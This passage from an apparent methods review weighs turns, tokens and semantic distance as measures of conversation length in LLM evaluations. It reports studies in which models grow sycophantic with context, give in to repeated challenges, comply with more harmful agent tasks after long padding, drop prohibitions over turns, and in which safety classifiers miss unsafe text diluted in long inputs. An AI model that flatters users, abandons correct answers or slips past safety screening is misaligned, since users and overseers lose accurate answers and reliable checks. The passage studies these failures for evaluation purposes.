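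The two models performed differently. Qwen3 32B did worse when the same work came in many small turns, as the turn clock predicts. Gemma3 12B did best with either very many small turns or very few large ones, and failed badly in between. The experiment did not hold the number of tokens fixed. Qwen3 32B wrote more in total when it had more turns, so the additional text could have contributed to its decline.

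What a model has to do in each turn also matters. When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look up a number at each turn, or only to add two numbers, accuracy stayed nearly perfect even over a hundred turns. When the models had to carry a running total from one turn to the next and add each new number to it, accuracy slowly declined.

### Different conversations at the same turn

Neergaard and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions after as many as 20 turns and varied the content of those turns. The 999 questions came from BoolQ, a standard test of reading and factual knowledge, and the models could also answer "I don't know". At turn 1, Qwen2.5-7B was correct 72 percent of the time, Phi-4-mini 61 percent and DeepSeek-7B 14 percent.

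Four kinds of conversation preceded the question. One consisted of procedural requests, such as asking the model to confirm that it would not guess. Another discussed topics related to the question. A third did the same with invented terms, and the fourth added nudges toward the wrong answer. The table gives regression coefficients for conversation length. A positive coefficient means that correct answers increased relative to incorrect ones as the conversation grew longer, and an asterisk marks coefficients that the researchers could distinguish from zero.

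| Earlier conversation | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural requests | +0.043* | +0.115* | +0.085* |
| Related topics | +0.011* | +0.028* | −0.004 |
| Invented terms | +0.022* | +0.023* | −0.002 |
| Misleading nudges | +0.013* | +0.008 | −0.015* |

In eight of the twelve combinations, answers were better in longer conversations. The only clear decline was in Qwen2.5-7B after misleading nudges. This model also said "I don't know" less often as the conversation went on, so a user would have seen more wrong answers and fewer warnings. An evaluator who tested only that combination would have concluded that more turns make answers worse, whereas testing only Phi-4-mini would have led to the opposite conclusion.

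The procedural conversations were meant to show the effect of length alone, but their content was not neutral. By turn 21 the model had been asked to rely only on widely accepted facts, read the question carefully and take its terms literally. Any of these requests might improve an answer, so the gains in the first row may come from good instructions rather than length. In the misleading conversations, the content worsened the answers. These conversations repeat the same five-turn pattern with a new nudge each time, so four times as many nudges precede the question at turn 21 as at turn 6.

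Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran much longer conversations with larger models. They had seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Each model had two kinds of 102-turn conversation. In one, an interviewer asked the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers scored how well each reply fitted the character. For other measures, they cut the recorded conversations at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so the questions were no harder late in a conversation than at the start.

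When users asked for ordinary help, the replies fitted the character significantly less well from turn 7 onward. In the interviews, the fit declined significantly only in the last turns. At turn 50, only the conversations where users asked for help had degraded. The difference remained when the researchers plotted the results by tokens, so longer replies in one kind of conversation can't explain it. The researchers suggest that practical tasks pull the model away from its role, while an interview keeps reminding it of that role.

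The models became safer as they lost character. At the start, models with a persona were more likely to help with harmful requests than the same models without one. Over the conversation they refused more of these requests and came to resemble the models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to hurt someone but refused it after 102 turns. The effect of the initial persona instruction fades, which a safety team would call an improvement and a games company might call a fault. Refusals of harmless requests went up in the interviews and down in the conversations about practical tasks.

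An automated judge did most of the scoring. It agreed with a human rater on 98 percent of the sampled refusals but on only 58 percent of the comparisons of general answer quality, so the study's safety result is firmer than its findings on answer quality. The conversations were also longer, by the researchers' count, than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

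Even in a repetitive task, late turns may be harder than early ones. Besides numbering the records in the ledger, Serval's model had to add two numbers at each turn and say whether it had seen a record before. The hazard for recognizing repeated records rose nearly sixfold, from 0.0019 per turn in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Part of the rise came from harder questions, because some repeats in the second half referred to records from 150 or 300 turns earlier, which could not occur near the start. On repeats from 5 or 40 turns earlier, the model did no worse, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also reported new records as old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, perhaps because it had many more records to confuse them with.

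### How far to trust a turn count

The main advantage of counting turns is that the evaluator controls the number. An evaluator can decide on 20 turns beforehand, and a wordy model can't inflate that number as it can a token count. A company can count turns in stored conversations without reading them, and anyone can understand a limit of 20 messages per user.

The count works best when the turns are alike. In the dictionary task, each turn contains one word and one total, so another laboratory that follows the same rules should be able to compare its turn 50 with the original. Turns in ordinary conversations vary much more. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that 36.4 percent of the turns in real conversations are largely self-contained, meaning the user could have sent them without the earlier messages. Someone who asks five unrelated questions and someone who revises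 one letter five times have both reached turn 5, but only the second needs the model to keep track of what came before. The same paper reports that models carry over errors and stylistic habits from their own past text, so earlier replies can still affect the answers to unrelated questions.

A turn can also contain any amount of work. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words from the dictionary a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not get beyond six. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, which would widen the range of work that one turn can contain.

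A result reported only in turns is therefore hard to reproduce. Another team would also need to know whether the count includes the scored question, how many passes an agent made per turn, what the user's messages contained and how much text the conversation held. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, the longest conversation with Nemotron-8B came to about 60,000 tokens and the longest with Qwen3-4B to about 110,000, although both models went through the same 102 turns.

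## Counting tokens

A token count distinguishes these two conversations, which have the same number of turns. It is also closer to what the model processes, which is one long sequence of tokens with markers separating the turns. But an evaluator has to decide which tokens to count, and that choice can change the total for the same conversation by a factor of 200.

### Which tokens to count

Suppose an agent handles ten requests from a user. The software supplies a system prompt of 2,000 tokens. In each turn, the user writes 50 tokens, the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning hidden from the user, a search tool returns 8,000 tokens of results, and the model replies in 300 tokens.

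| What the evaluator counts | Tokens after ten turns |
|---|---|
| User messages | 500 |
| User messages and visible replies | 3,500 |
| Everything, including the system prompt, tool output and hidden reasoning | 100,500 |
| Text still in the context, if the software deletes the reasoning of earlier turns | 87,000 |

All four figures are correct, and a paper that reports only "tokens" could mean any of them. The first is the easiest to set in advance, and the last comes closest to counting what can affect the next reply.

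Usage logs can give a fifth figure. The software sends the whole history with every request, so a log that adds up the tokens of all requests counts the first message again at every later turn. The friendly chat from the earlier table has 20 turns of 300 tokens, or 6,000 tokens of text, but such a log would show 63,000.

Each family of models also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same transcript can contain more tokens for one model than for another. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens drawn from a single tokenizer. They recounted the padding for DeepSeek-V3.1 but could not for Grok 4 Fast, whose tokenizer is not available. "200,000 tokens" may therefore be a different length for Grok 4 Fast than for GPT-4.1-nano, and the researchers advise caution in comparing models.

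An evaluator can avoid this by counting words or characters, which are the same for every model. But these counts show less precisely how close a conversation is to a model's limit, because context windows are measured in tokens. An English text usually has somewhat more tokens than words.

### Total tokens and tokens in the context

Once the software deletes or summarizes old text, the number of tokens in the context differs from the total number exchanged. It also matters which text the software deletes. In *FRONTALK* (2026), by Wu, Xue and colleagues, models build a website over ten turns. When a dialogue outgrew a model's context window, the software deleted the model's earliest replies and kept all of the user's instructions, so the model could still see what the user had asked for at turn 1, but not the code it had written in response.

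The two counts can diverge widely in speech models. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that listen and speak at the same time, and plotted the results against minutes of audio. A simulated user held 90 conversations of up to ten minutes with each model, and an automated judge rated the quality of what the model said from 1 to 5. PersonaPlex fell from 4.90 in the first minute to 1.08 in the tenth. Raon-SpeechChat fell from 4.62 to 1.03, mostly in the last three minutes. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed above 4 but increasingly failed to answer at all, missing 8 percent of its chances to respond in the first minute and 76 percent in the tenth.

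PersonaPlex adds one position, the equivalent of a token, for every 80 milliseconds of audio, so a minute always adds 750 positions. The rate varies for the other two models. MiniCPM-o 4.5 adds 13 to 32 positions per second, or 780 to 1,920 per minute, and Raon-SpeechChat adds 1,500 to 2,250 per minute. Two ten-minute conversations with MiniCPM-o 4.5 could therefore differ in number of positions by more than a factor of two.

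Silence also takes up positions in the context, unlike in a text chat. A five-minute pause adds 3,750 positions to PersonaPlex's context. Kim and colleagues played the models a fact, then silence, then a question about the fact. PersonaPlex could not recall the fact after five minutes of silence, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered about 85 percent of the questions correctly after ten.

PersonaPlex lost earlier information because it keeps only the latest 240 seconds of context, or 3,000 positions. After four minutes, the number of tokens in context therefore stays constant while the total keeps rising. Its quality score kept falling, from 4.22 in the fourth minute to 1.08 in the tenth. A chart of quality against tokens currently in context would place this whole decline at a single point on the horizontal axis.

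Counting total tokens would spread the decline out, but the total includes deleted audio, which can't directly affect the next reply. Kim and colleagues also ran PersonaPlex with a much shorter context, which held the opening prompt, the first frame of the dialogue and roughly the last ten seconds. In minutes 8 to 10, its average quality was 4.28, compared with 1.29 for the unmodified model, so the text and audio still in the context mattered more than the total. Perhaps the 240-second window kept feeding the model its own faulty speech, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but the experiment did not test this.

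Even the number of tokens currently in context was not enough to predict whether Raon-SpeechChat would break down. When the model kept its whole prompt along with the first few frames and the last ten seconds, no session broke down before the 20-minute mark. When it kept only the first four positions and the last ten seconds, 99 percent of sessions ended early because the model had stopped responding. Based on token count alone, the first setup should have failed sooner because its context was longer.

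### Absolute length and dilution

Tokens would be a good clock if more text made a model worse, and there are two ways this could happen. One is absolute length: the model processes its whole input less well as the input grows, whatever the text says, perhaps because it rarely saw such long inputs in training. The other is dilution, in which the relevant text becomes a smaller share of the whole. If r is the number of relevant tokens and L is the length of the context, the share is

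s = r / L

An instruction of 200 tokens makes up 20 percent of a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.4 percent of one of 50,000.

Dilution can affect a model through attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text. For each new token, the model distributes weights over the tokens in its context. These weights sum to one, so any weight on newly added text leaves less for the rest of the context.

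In ordinary conversations, length and dilution grow together. Repeating the relevant text separates them, because it makes the context longer without lowering the share of relevant text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, used this idea to test safety classifiers rather than chat models. These classifiers label text as safe or unsafe, and companies use them to screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. In one condition, the researchers hid an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text, and in the other they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage. They measured length in words. The table gives the average share of unsafe texts that the classifiers detected.

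| Filler | At 256 words | At 32,768 words | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

Without dilution, detection fell about a third as much as with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and attribute the remaining drop to length, for instance to the limits of a model's context window. This split is approximate, because the copies that keep the share of unsafe material constant also increase its amount. The text contains 128 times as much unsafe material at 32,768 words as at 256, and the extra evidence may have hidden part of the drop caused by length.

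Results also varied widely between the classifiers behind these averages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still detected 69 percent of the unsafe passages in the longest harmless text, down from 84 percent. WildGuard-7B fell from 86 percent to almost none, partly because 40 percent of its answers at that length were in a format the software could not read. More text did not always worsen detection, since NemotronGuardV2-8B did its worst at 4,096 words and then recovered slightly.

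Other measurements support dilution. The classifiers' ability to recognize safe text dropped by only 1.3 points on average, so they had not simply stopped working. In the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues examined internally, attention on the unsafe passage fell by only a factor of three to five as the text grew 128 times longer, but this was still enough to matter. When the researchers let these classifiers see only the unsafe passage, detection rose from 48 to 70 percent. It dropped to 24 percent when they saw the same amount of random filler instead, so shortening the text helped only if it kept the relevant part.

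These results bear directly on evaluators who use a classifier to judge long transcripts. They are weaker evidence about chat models, which write replies instead of choosing labels, but chat models may lose track of some instructions in a similar way. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether 12 models from eight providers followed requirements and prohibitions. Compliance with the prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with the requirements held at 100 percent.

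Gamage's explanation is that obeying a prohibition leaves no trace in the conversation, so the original instruction has to compete with more and more text. When the model obeys a positive instruction, such as one to end every reply with a reference number, it adds another example to the context. As with the copied passage in *LongGuard*, the relevant text then grows with the conversation. Two instructions in the same system prompt can therefore lose their effect at different rates, even though the token count is the same for both.

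If dilution is the mechanism, an evaluator should plot behavior against the share s, or against tokens since the relevant text last appeared. A plain token count works as a substitute only when the amount of relevant text is fixed. Suppose a user states a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation about meals. After 50,000 tokens, text about the allergy makes up a smaller share of the context, and last appeared further back, if the user mentioned it only once than if it came up before every recipe.

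### A test that limited something else

If length harms a chat model, shortening its context should help. In *FRONTALK*, Wu and colleagues seem to report such a test. They describe long-context degradation as a problem for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which became much less successful at carrying out each new request in later turns. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up better. When the researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 12 of the dialogues, it passed 42.0 percent of the checks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 44.6 percent with 20,000 and 47.8 percent with 10,000.

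The paper's text attributes this to a smaller context window, but according to the table's caption, the limits applied to the model's output. The caption is probably right, because the table lists 6 percent of outputs as truncated even in a comparison run where the model received all ten requests in a single message and there was no history to delete.

A limit on output shortens the context indirectly, because each reply becomes part of the history, but it also changes the replies. At the 10,000-token limit, 88 percent of outputs were truncated, so the model was working from different code as well as less of it. With only 12 dialogues, the six-point gain could also be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that a shorter context helps, and it can't show how many tokens of history Claude Sonnet 4 can handle.

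*FRONTALK* also describes a kind of forgetting that has little to do with the amount of text. GPT-4o handled long contexts fairly well, yet its final websites had lost 21 percent of the features it had built correctly in earlier turns. This typically happened when two requests concerned the same part of the page and the model overwrote its earlier code instead of adding to it. A request for a second button in a menu could erase the first button after 5,000 tokens, while 50,000 tokens of work on other pages might leave it intact.

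### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

Hadeliya and colleagues added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests with tools such as search engines and email. At 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40 percent of the harmful tasks, up from about 5 percent without padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes refusals as "half as high", which would be about 40 percent. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

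In long contexts, both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast became much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A safety team that looked only at refusals could miss this and conclude that long contexts make GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast did refuse less often, but it had also become unable to complete tasks, harmful or not. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect caution either, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. The model refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability to complete tasks continued to decline.

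Padding of the same length had different effects depending on its content and position. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks after passages of fiction, fewer after encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task, fewer still after random tokens, and the fewest after a list of other tasks it was supposed to ignore. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The researchers suggest that padding placed after the task separates the instructions from the point where the model has to act on them.

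Total tokens therefore fail as an ideal clock here, because the kind and position of the text still help predict the result. Counting only the tokens between the instructions and the reply might work better, but the kind of padding would still matter. The experiment also put all the padding into the prompt at once. A conversation would spread the text over many turns and include the model's own replies, so the 200,000-token results may not apply to a chat of that length.

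### Agreeing more after irrelevant conversation

A long context can also change how a model treats the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 34,416 tokens of conversation each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each scenario ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user was at all at fault.

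The models answered under four conditions: with no context, with the student's real conversations, with a profile of the student condensed from those conversations, or with synthetic conversations as long as the real ones. The synthetic conversations dealt with facts and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, under each other condition.

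| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Condensed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | no significant change | no significant change |

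Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that told them nothing about the user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, the increase was about as large as after real conversations of the same length. This is consistent with measuring length in tokens, since the amount of text was the same and its relevance to the user made little difference. But it doesn't establish that length was the cause, because ChatGPT wrote the replies in the synthetic conversations and the models might have picked up an agreeable tone from them.

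The study also doesn't show how sycophancy changes with the number of tokens, because Jain and colleagues compared having a context with having none and did not report results by context length. The students' conversations ranged from 4,379 to 116,129 tokens, and the shortest might have affected sycophancy as much as the longest.

The results for the condensed profiles are harder to explain by token count. A profile summarizes the conversations, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it had almost four times the effect of the full conversations, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was even larger. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may account for part of the increase. A product that replaces old messages with a summary of the user could make the model more sycophantic while shortening the context.

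Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense with 55 percent of the synthetic contexts and 38 percent of the real ones, and the researchers excluded these cases. Its increases of 15 and 25 points therefore describe only the contexts it could handle. An evaluator testing whether long contexts break a model would have to count the excluded cases as failures.

### A pasted manual and an argument

Counting tokens is most useful when a model has to find or remember something and the rest of the text makes that harder. Examples include recalling a fact from early in the conversation, keeping to an instruction the user gave once, and spotting an unsafe sentence in a long document. Even then, evaluators should report which text they counted, which tokenizer they used, whether the software had deleted any text, and where the relevant text appeared. Without those details, another team could match the token count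 and still test a very different context.

Token count is much less useful when the effect depends on what the text does to the conversation. Suppose a user pastes in a 20,000-token dishwasher manual and asks how to clean the filter. That one turn has ten times as many tokens as the whole 20-turn dispute over a single fact in the earlier example. The manual might make the model overlook a detail, but it gives the model no reason to abandon a correct answer. If the model gives in to the nineteenth objection in the dispute, that failure will appear near the start of a chart plotted by tokens, far earlier than the second question from the user with the manual.

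## Measuring how far the conversation has moved in meaning

A 20,000-token dishwasher manual and a question about its filter are on the same subject, so a user who sends both has hardly moved in meaning. A user who goes from a soup recipe to a cousin's wedding has moved a long way in a few dozen tokens. To measure this movement, a program first has to turn each message into numbers.

### From messages to distances

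This program is called an embedding model, and the list of numbers it produces for a message is an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A real embedding can contain thousands of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning of its own. The geometry works the same way with two numbers, which you can draw as an arrow on paper.

Cosine distance measures how far apart two arrows point, ignoring how long they are:

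d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and a · b is 0.8, so their distance is 0.2.

If e₍t₎ is the embedding of the user's message at turn t, then

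step size: s(t) = d(e₍t−1₎, e₍t₎)

semantic path length: L(t) = s(2) + s(3) + … + s(t)

semantic displacement: D(t) = d(e₍1₎, e₍t₎)

Here is an invented conversation that leaves its topic and comes back.

| Turn | User's message is about | Embedding | Step size | Path length | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a recipe for tomato soup | (1, 0) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | serving the soup at a cousin's wedding | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
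| 3 | what to write in the wedding card | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | how much soup the guests will eat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | another tomato soup recipe | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

At turn 5 the user is back at the starting point, so the displacement is zero, even though the path length is 1.2. An evaluator who plots behavior against displacement would put turn 5 at the same position on that axis as turn 1.

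At turn 3, the displacement (1.0) is greater than the distance travelled (0.6), which would be impossible on a map. It can happen here because cosine distance is close to zero for small changes of direction. A quarter turn made in one jump adds 1.0 to the path length, while the same quarter turn made in nine equal steps adds only 0.14. A conversation that drifts gradually can therefore end up on a completely different subject with almost no path length. Evaluators who want gradual and sudden changes to count equally can instead add up the angles between the arrows, since nine steps of 10 degrees add up to the same 90 degrees as one jump.

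Each formula suits a different explanation of why a model degrades. Displacement would be the right measure if instructions and examples from the start of a conversation became less useful as the subject moved away from them. Step size would be right if a sudden change of subject made the model perform worse, and path length would be right if every change did some lasting damage.

Researchers have invented many other measures of this kind. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, computed several for about 2,100 conversations in which people rated their satisfaction with an AI assistant. These include the average distance between consecutive turns (which they call volatility), the largest single jump, the average distance of the model's replies from the first prompt, and the distance of the whole conversation from the user's stated goal. A statistical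 model using only such measures picked the higher-rated conversation in 68 percent of pairs. A language model that read the transcripts did so in 70 percent, and a combination of the two did so in 80 percent.

This shows that the movement of a conversation contains information about how well it went, but not all of the 68 percent comes from movement. The features also include response times and the number of turns, and ratings fell as the number of turns rose. In troubleshooting, satisfaction was related to how far the conversation had drifted from the user's goal. Gooding and Grefenstette found no such relationship in brainstorming, where the user may want to wander. The same distance is therefore not equivalent in the two tasks, at least when the outcome measured is satisfaction.

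### Why path length is almost a turn count

Every message that differs from the one before adds a positive distance, so path length keeps growing as long as the conversation does. It equals the number of steps multiplied by their average size:

L(t) = (t − 1) × average step size

Suppose a set of conversations runs from 2 to 8 turns, with average step sizes between 0.35 and 0.45. The number of steps varies by a factor of seven, and their average size by a factor of 1.3. Almost all the variation in path length comes from the number of turns, so if path length predicted failure in this set, it would mostly be because the number of turns did.

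Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show in *PSYCHOPASS* how completely path length can stand in for the number of turns. They used 7,525 adversarial conversations of up to eight turns and trained classifiers to predict whether the simulated user had succeeded. Successful conversations stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while unsuccessful ones ran to the limit, so the number of turns was almost enough to predict the outcome. The classifiers scored 0.991 on AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. The score was still 0.991 after the researchers removed the number of turns from the data, because the classifiers used path length instead.

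They then cut the conversations to six turns each, which left 2,926 of them, and the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The shape of the path still carried some information, but far less than the first result suggested. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting such results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths, and using the difference to measure how much of the result is due to length alone.

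### A "protective" distance

The most detailed study of semantic distance and failure is the survival analysis by Li and colleagues, who found that sudden shifts in meaning made failure more likely, while accumulated distance seemed to protect the model. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 700 questions in 39 subjects and challenged each correct answer up to eight times, producing 36,951 turns.

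They measured semantic distance in three ways. "Prompt-to-prompt drift" is the step size defined above, and "cumulative drift" is the path length. "Context-to-prompt drift" compares the new message with everything said before it:

context-to-prompt drift at turn t = d(c₍t−1₎, e₍t₎)

where c₍t−1₎ is a single embedding of the whole conversation through the previous turn. The researchers also recorded the length of each prompt, the subject, the difficulty of the question and the model.

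They fitted three kinds of survival model. A Cox model starts with a baseline hazard for each turn and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the state of the conversation at that turn:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ s(t) + β₂ L(t) + …)

Here exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio for step size, the factor by which the hazard changes when the step size rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. An accelerated failure time model, or AFT model, predicts the turn of failure, T, directly:

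log T = μ + σε

where ε is random noise, σ sets how much it matters, and μ depends on a summary of the conversation. A feature that raises μ by 0.69 doubles the typical survival time. The third kind, a random survival forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees.

In the Cox model, larger steps raised the hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.6 for GPT-4o. Greater cumulative drift went with a lower hazard for every model, with ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may adapt after several shifts without failing. If they are right, cumulative drift would be an odd measure of conversation length, since the hazard would fall as drift accumulated.

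But longer distances can go with longer survival even if distance has no effect, just as the total number of objections seemed to protect the model in the earlier example. Suppose every step in every conversation has a size of 0.4. A conversation that fails at turn 3 has taken two steps and travelled 0.8, while one that lasts to turn 8 has taken seven steps and travelled 2.8. Total distance then predicts survival perfectly, but only because conversations that last longer have more steps to add up.

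The AFT models are exposed to this problem because their inputs are summaries of whole conversations. If the summary adds up the distance until the language model fails, the sum depends on when the failure happened, which is what the AFT model is supposed to predict. Adding up the distance over all eight planned messages, including those after a failure, would remove this dependence.

The AFT models' accuracy gives some reason to suspect that their inputs contain the outcome they are supposed to predict. The researchers scored predictions at each turn with the Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, where 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50 percent scores 0.25. The log-normal AFT model scored 0.265 at turn 4 and 0.000 at turn 8, although forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead. The basic Cox model scored 0.446 at turn 8, which is worse than the constant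 guess, so the comparison may have another flaw.

### What the Cox model can still show

The Cox model avoids the birthday problem because it compares conversations at the same turn. If every step covers a distance of 0.4, all the conversations still running at turn 3 have travelled 0.8, and the model shows no relationship between distance and failure. It can show one only if some of these conversations have travelled further than others. The hazard ratios below 1 for cumulative drift came from a Cox model, so they need another explanation.

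One explanation is that large jumps in meaning remove fragile conversations early. Suppose half of the conversations are about questions the model is sure of and never fail, while the other half are fragile. A large early jump makes 80 percent of the fragile conversations fail, and a small one makes 20 percent fail. At the next turn, half of the remaining fragile conversations fail, regardless of the size of the earlier jump.

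| Out of 100 conversations | After a large early jump | After a small early jump |
|---|---|---|
| Sure conversations still running | 50 | 50 |
| Fragile conversations still running | 10 | 40 |
| Failures at the next turn | 5 of 60 (8%) | 20 of 90 (22%) |

The conversations that moved further in meaning now have a much lower hazard, even though the early jump only did harm. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only in four broad bands from elementary to professional. A model can be sure of one college-level question and unsure of another, so this effect could still occur within each band.

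The two drift measures also overlap. The user's current step counts both as step size and towards the path length, so its total effect is the product of the two hazard ratios. If the ratio is 4.6 for step size and, say, 0.5 for cumulative drift, a one-unit step multiplies the current hazard by 2.3, not 4.6. One unit is a very large step, equal to the distance between identical meaning and no meaning in common. If the researchers entered the distances without rescaling them, a step that is larger by 0.3 would multiply the hazard by about 1.3 on these figures.

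Their tests also showed that the effect of step size changed over the conversation, which violates an assumption of the Cox model, so they treat its hazard ratios as averages. For GPT-4o, a ratio of 4.6 could be the average of a much stronger effect at some turns and a weaker one at others.

Another of the paper's results seems to contradict the protective effect. Li and colleagues describe their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. This group had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. If more drift protects the language model, the high-risk group should have survived longer. The group's description may be wrong, however. The paper lists slightly different survival times for the high-risk group under each statistical model, from 4.1 to 4.6 turns, which suggests that each one sorted the conversations by its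 own predicted risk instead of by drift. In that case the difference in survival between the groups is not evidence of the direction of the drift effect.

### Eight challenges to the same answer

The result for sudden shifts is less vulnerable to these problems, because step size doesn't accumulate. But the shifts probably weren't changes of topic. The user's messages came from eight fixed templates, including "Are you sure?", a rude demand to think again, a claim of expertise and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer, and all of them concern the same question. A large step in this dataset often means the user switched from one kind of pressure to another.

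The templates come from *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which used them in two experiments. In one, the user repeated the same message at every turn. Identical messages have identical embeddings, so the step size is zero from the second repetition onward. In the other, the user sent all the different messages in a random order, so the distances at any given turn vary only with the order of a small set of messages.

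This makes it hard to tell distance from pressure. If the suggestion of a wrong answer is both unusually persuasive and unusually far from the other messages, step size will predict failure even if the model doesn't react to distance. The same overlap could also make total distance look protective in the Cox model, because a conversation that has already been through the most distant messages has travelled further and has only the less persuasive ones left.

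An evaluator could separate the effects of semantic distance and user pressure by writing several versions of each challenge that make the same argument, some close to the previous message in wording and subject and others far from it. If all the versions put equal pressure on the model, a difference in failure rates between the close and distant versions would be better evidence that distance matters.

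### Changing the subject on purpose

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) varied the step size while holding the number of turns at 20. They took questions from tests of factual accuracy, refusal and sycophancy, and ordered them so that each was as similar as possible to the one before. For comparison, they shuffled the questions, which made the steps much larger. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

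One study measured whether a behavior persisted from one reply to the next. Its score adds the probability that the model repeats the behavior after showing it to the probability that the model avoids the behavior again after avoiding it. A score of 1 means the last reply doesn't help predict the next, and a score of 2 means the model never switches between showing and avoiding the behavior. The average score was 1.31 with similar questions and 1.06 with shuffled ones.

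The difference was largest for refusals. With similar questions from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after complying. With shuffled questions, the figures were 75 and 66 percent.

Some of this persistence would appear even without any memory of the conversation, because a model is likely to treat two similar questions the same way in separate chats. Simhi and colleagues therefore also compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after different earlier behavior. The scores ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, depending on the dataset, so the model's last reply still mattered, but less than the original scores suggest.

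In a further experiment, Simhi and colleagues alternated between two topics. Each step was large, but the displacement fell every other turn, when the user returned to the first topic. The researchers checked whether persistence in behavior matched a measurement of the models' internal activity. The two were strongly correlated across models and datasets when consecutive questions were similar, but the correlation disappeared when topics alternated or questions were shuffled. It returned when only the immediately preceding question was on the same topic. The latest step therefore seems to matter more than the distance from the start.

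A change of subject can then help after a wrong answer and harm after a good one, because it makes the model less likely to continue in the same way. This might also help explain why larger steps raised the hazard in the study by Li and colleagues. Every conversation still running had only correct answers so far, so anything that weakened this tendency to continue would raise the risk of a first mistake. The comparison is loose, though, because their users never left the original question.

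If a unit is to measure conversation length, each one should correspond to a similar amount of degradation. Steps in meaning cannot meet this requirement because they sometimes make the model perform better. Step size may still be useful for prediction when combined with other inputs, including what the model did in its last reply.

### Current location instead of distance travelled

Distance also leaves out direction. If two users start by debugging code, and one moves to writing a cover letter while the other moves to talking about a recent loss, both conversations might cover the same semantic distance, but there is little reason to expect the same effect on the model.

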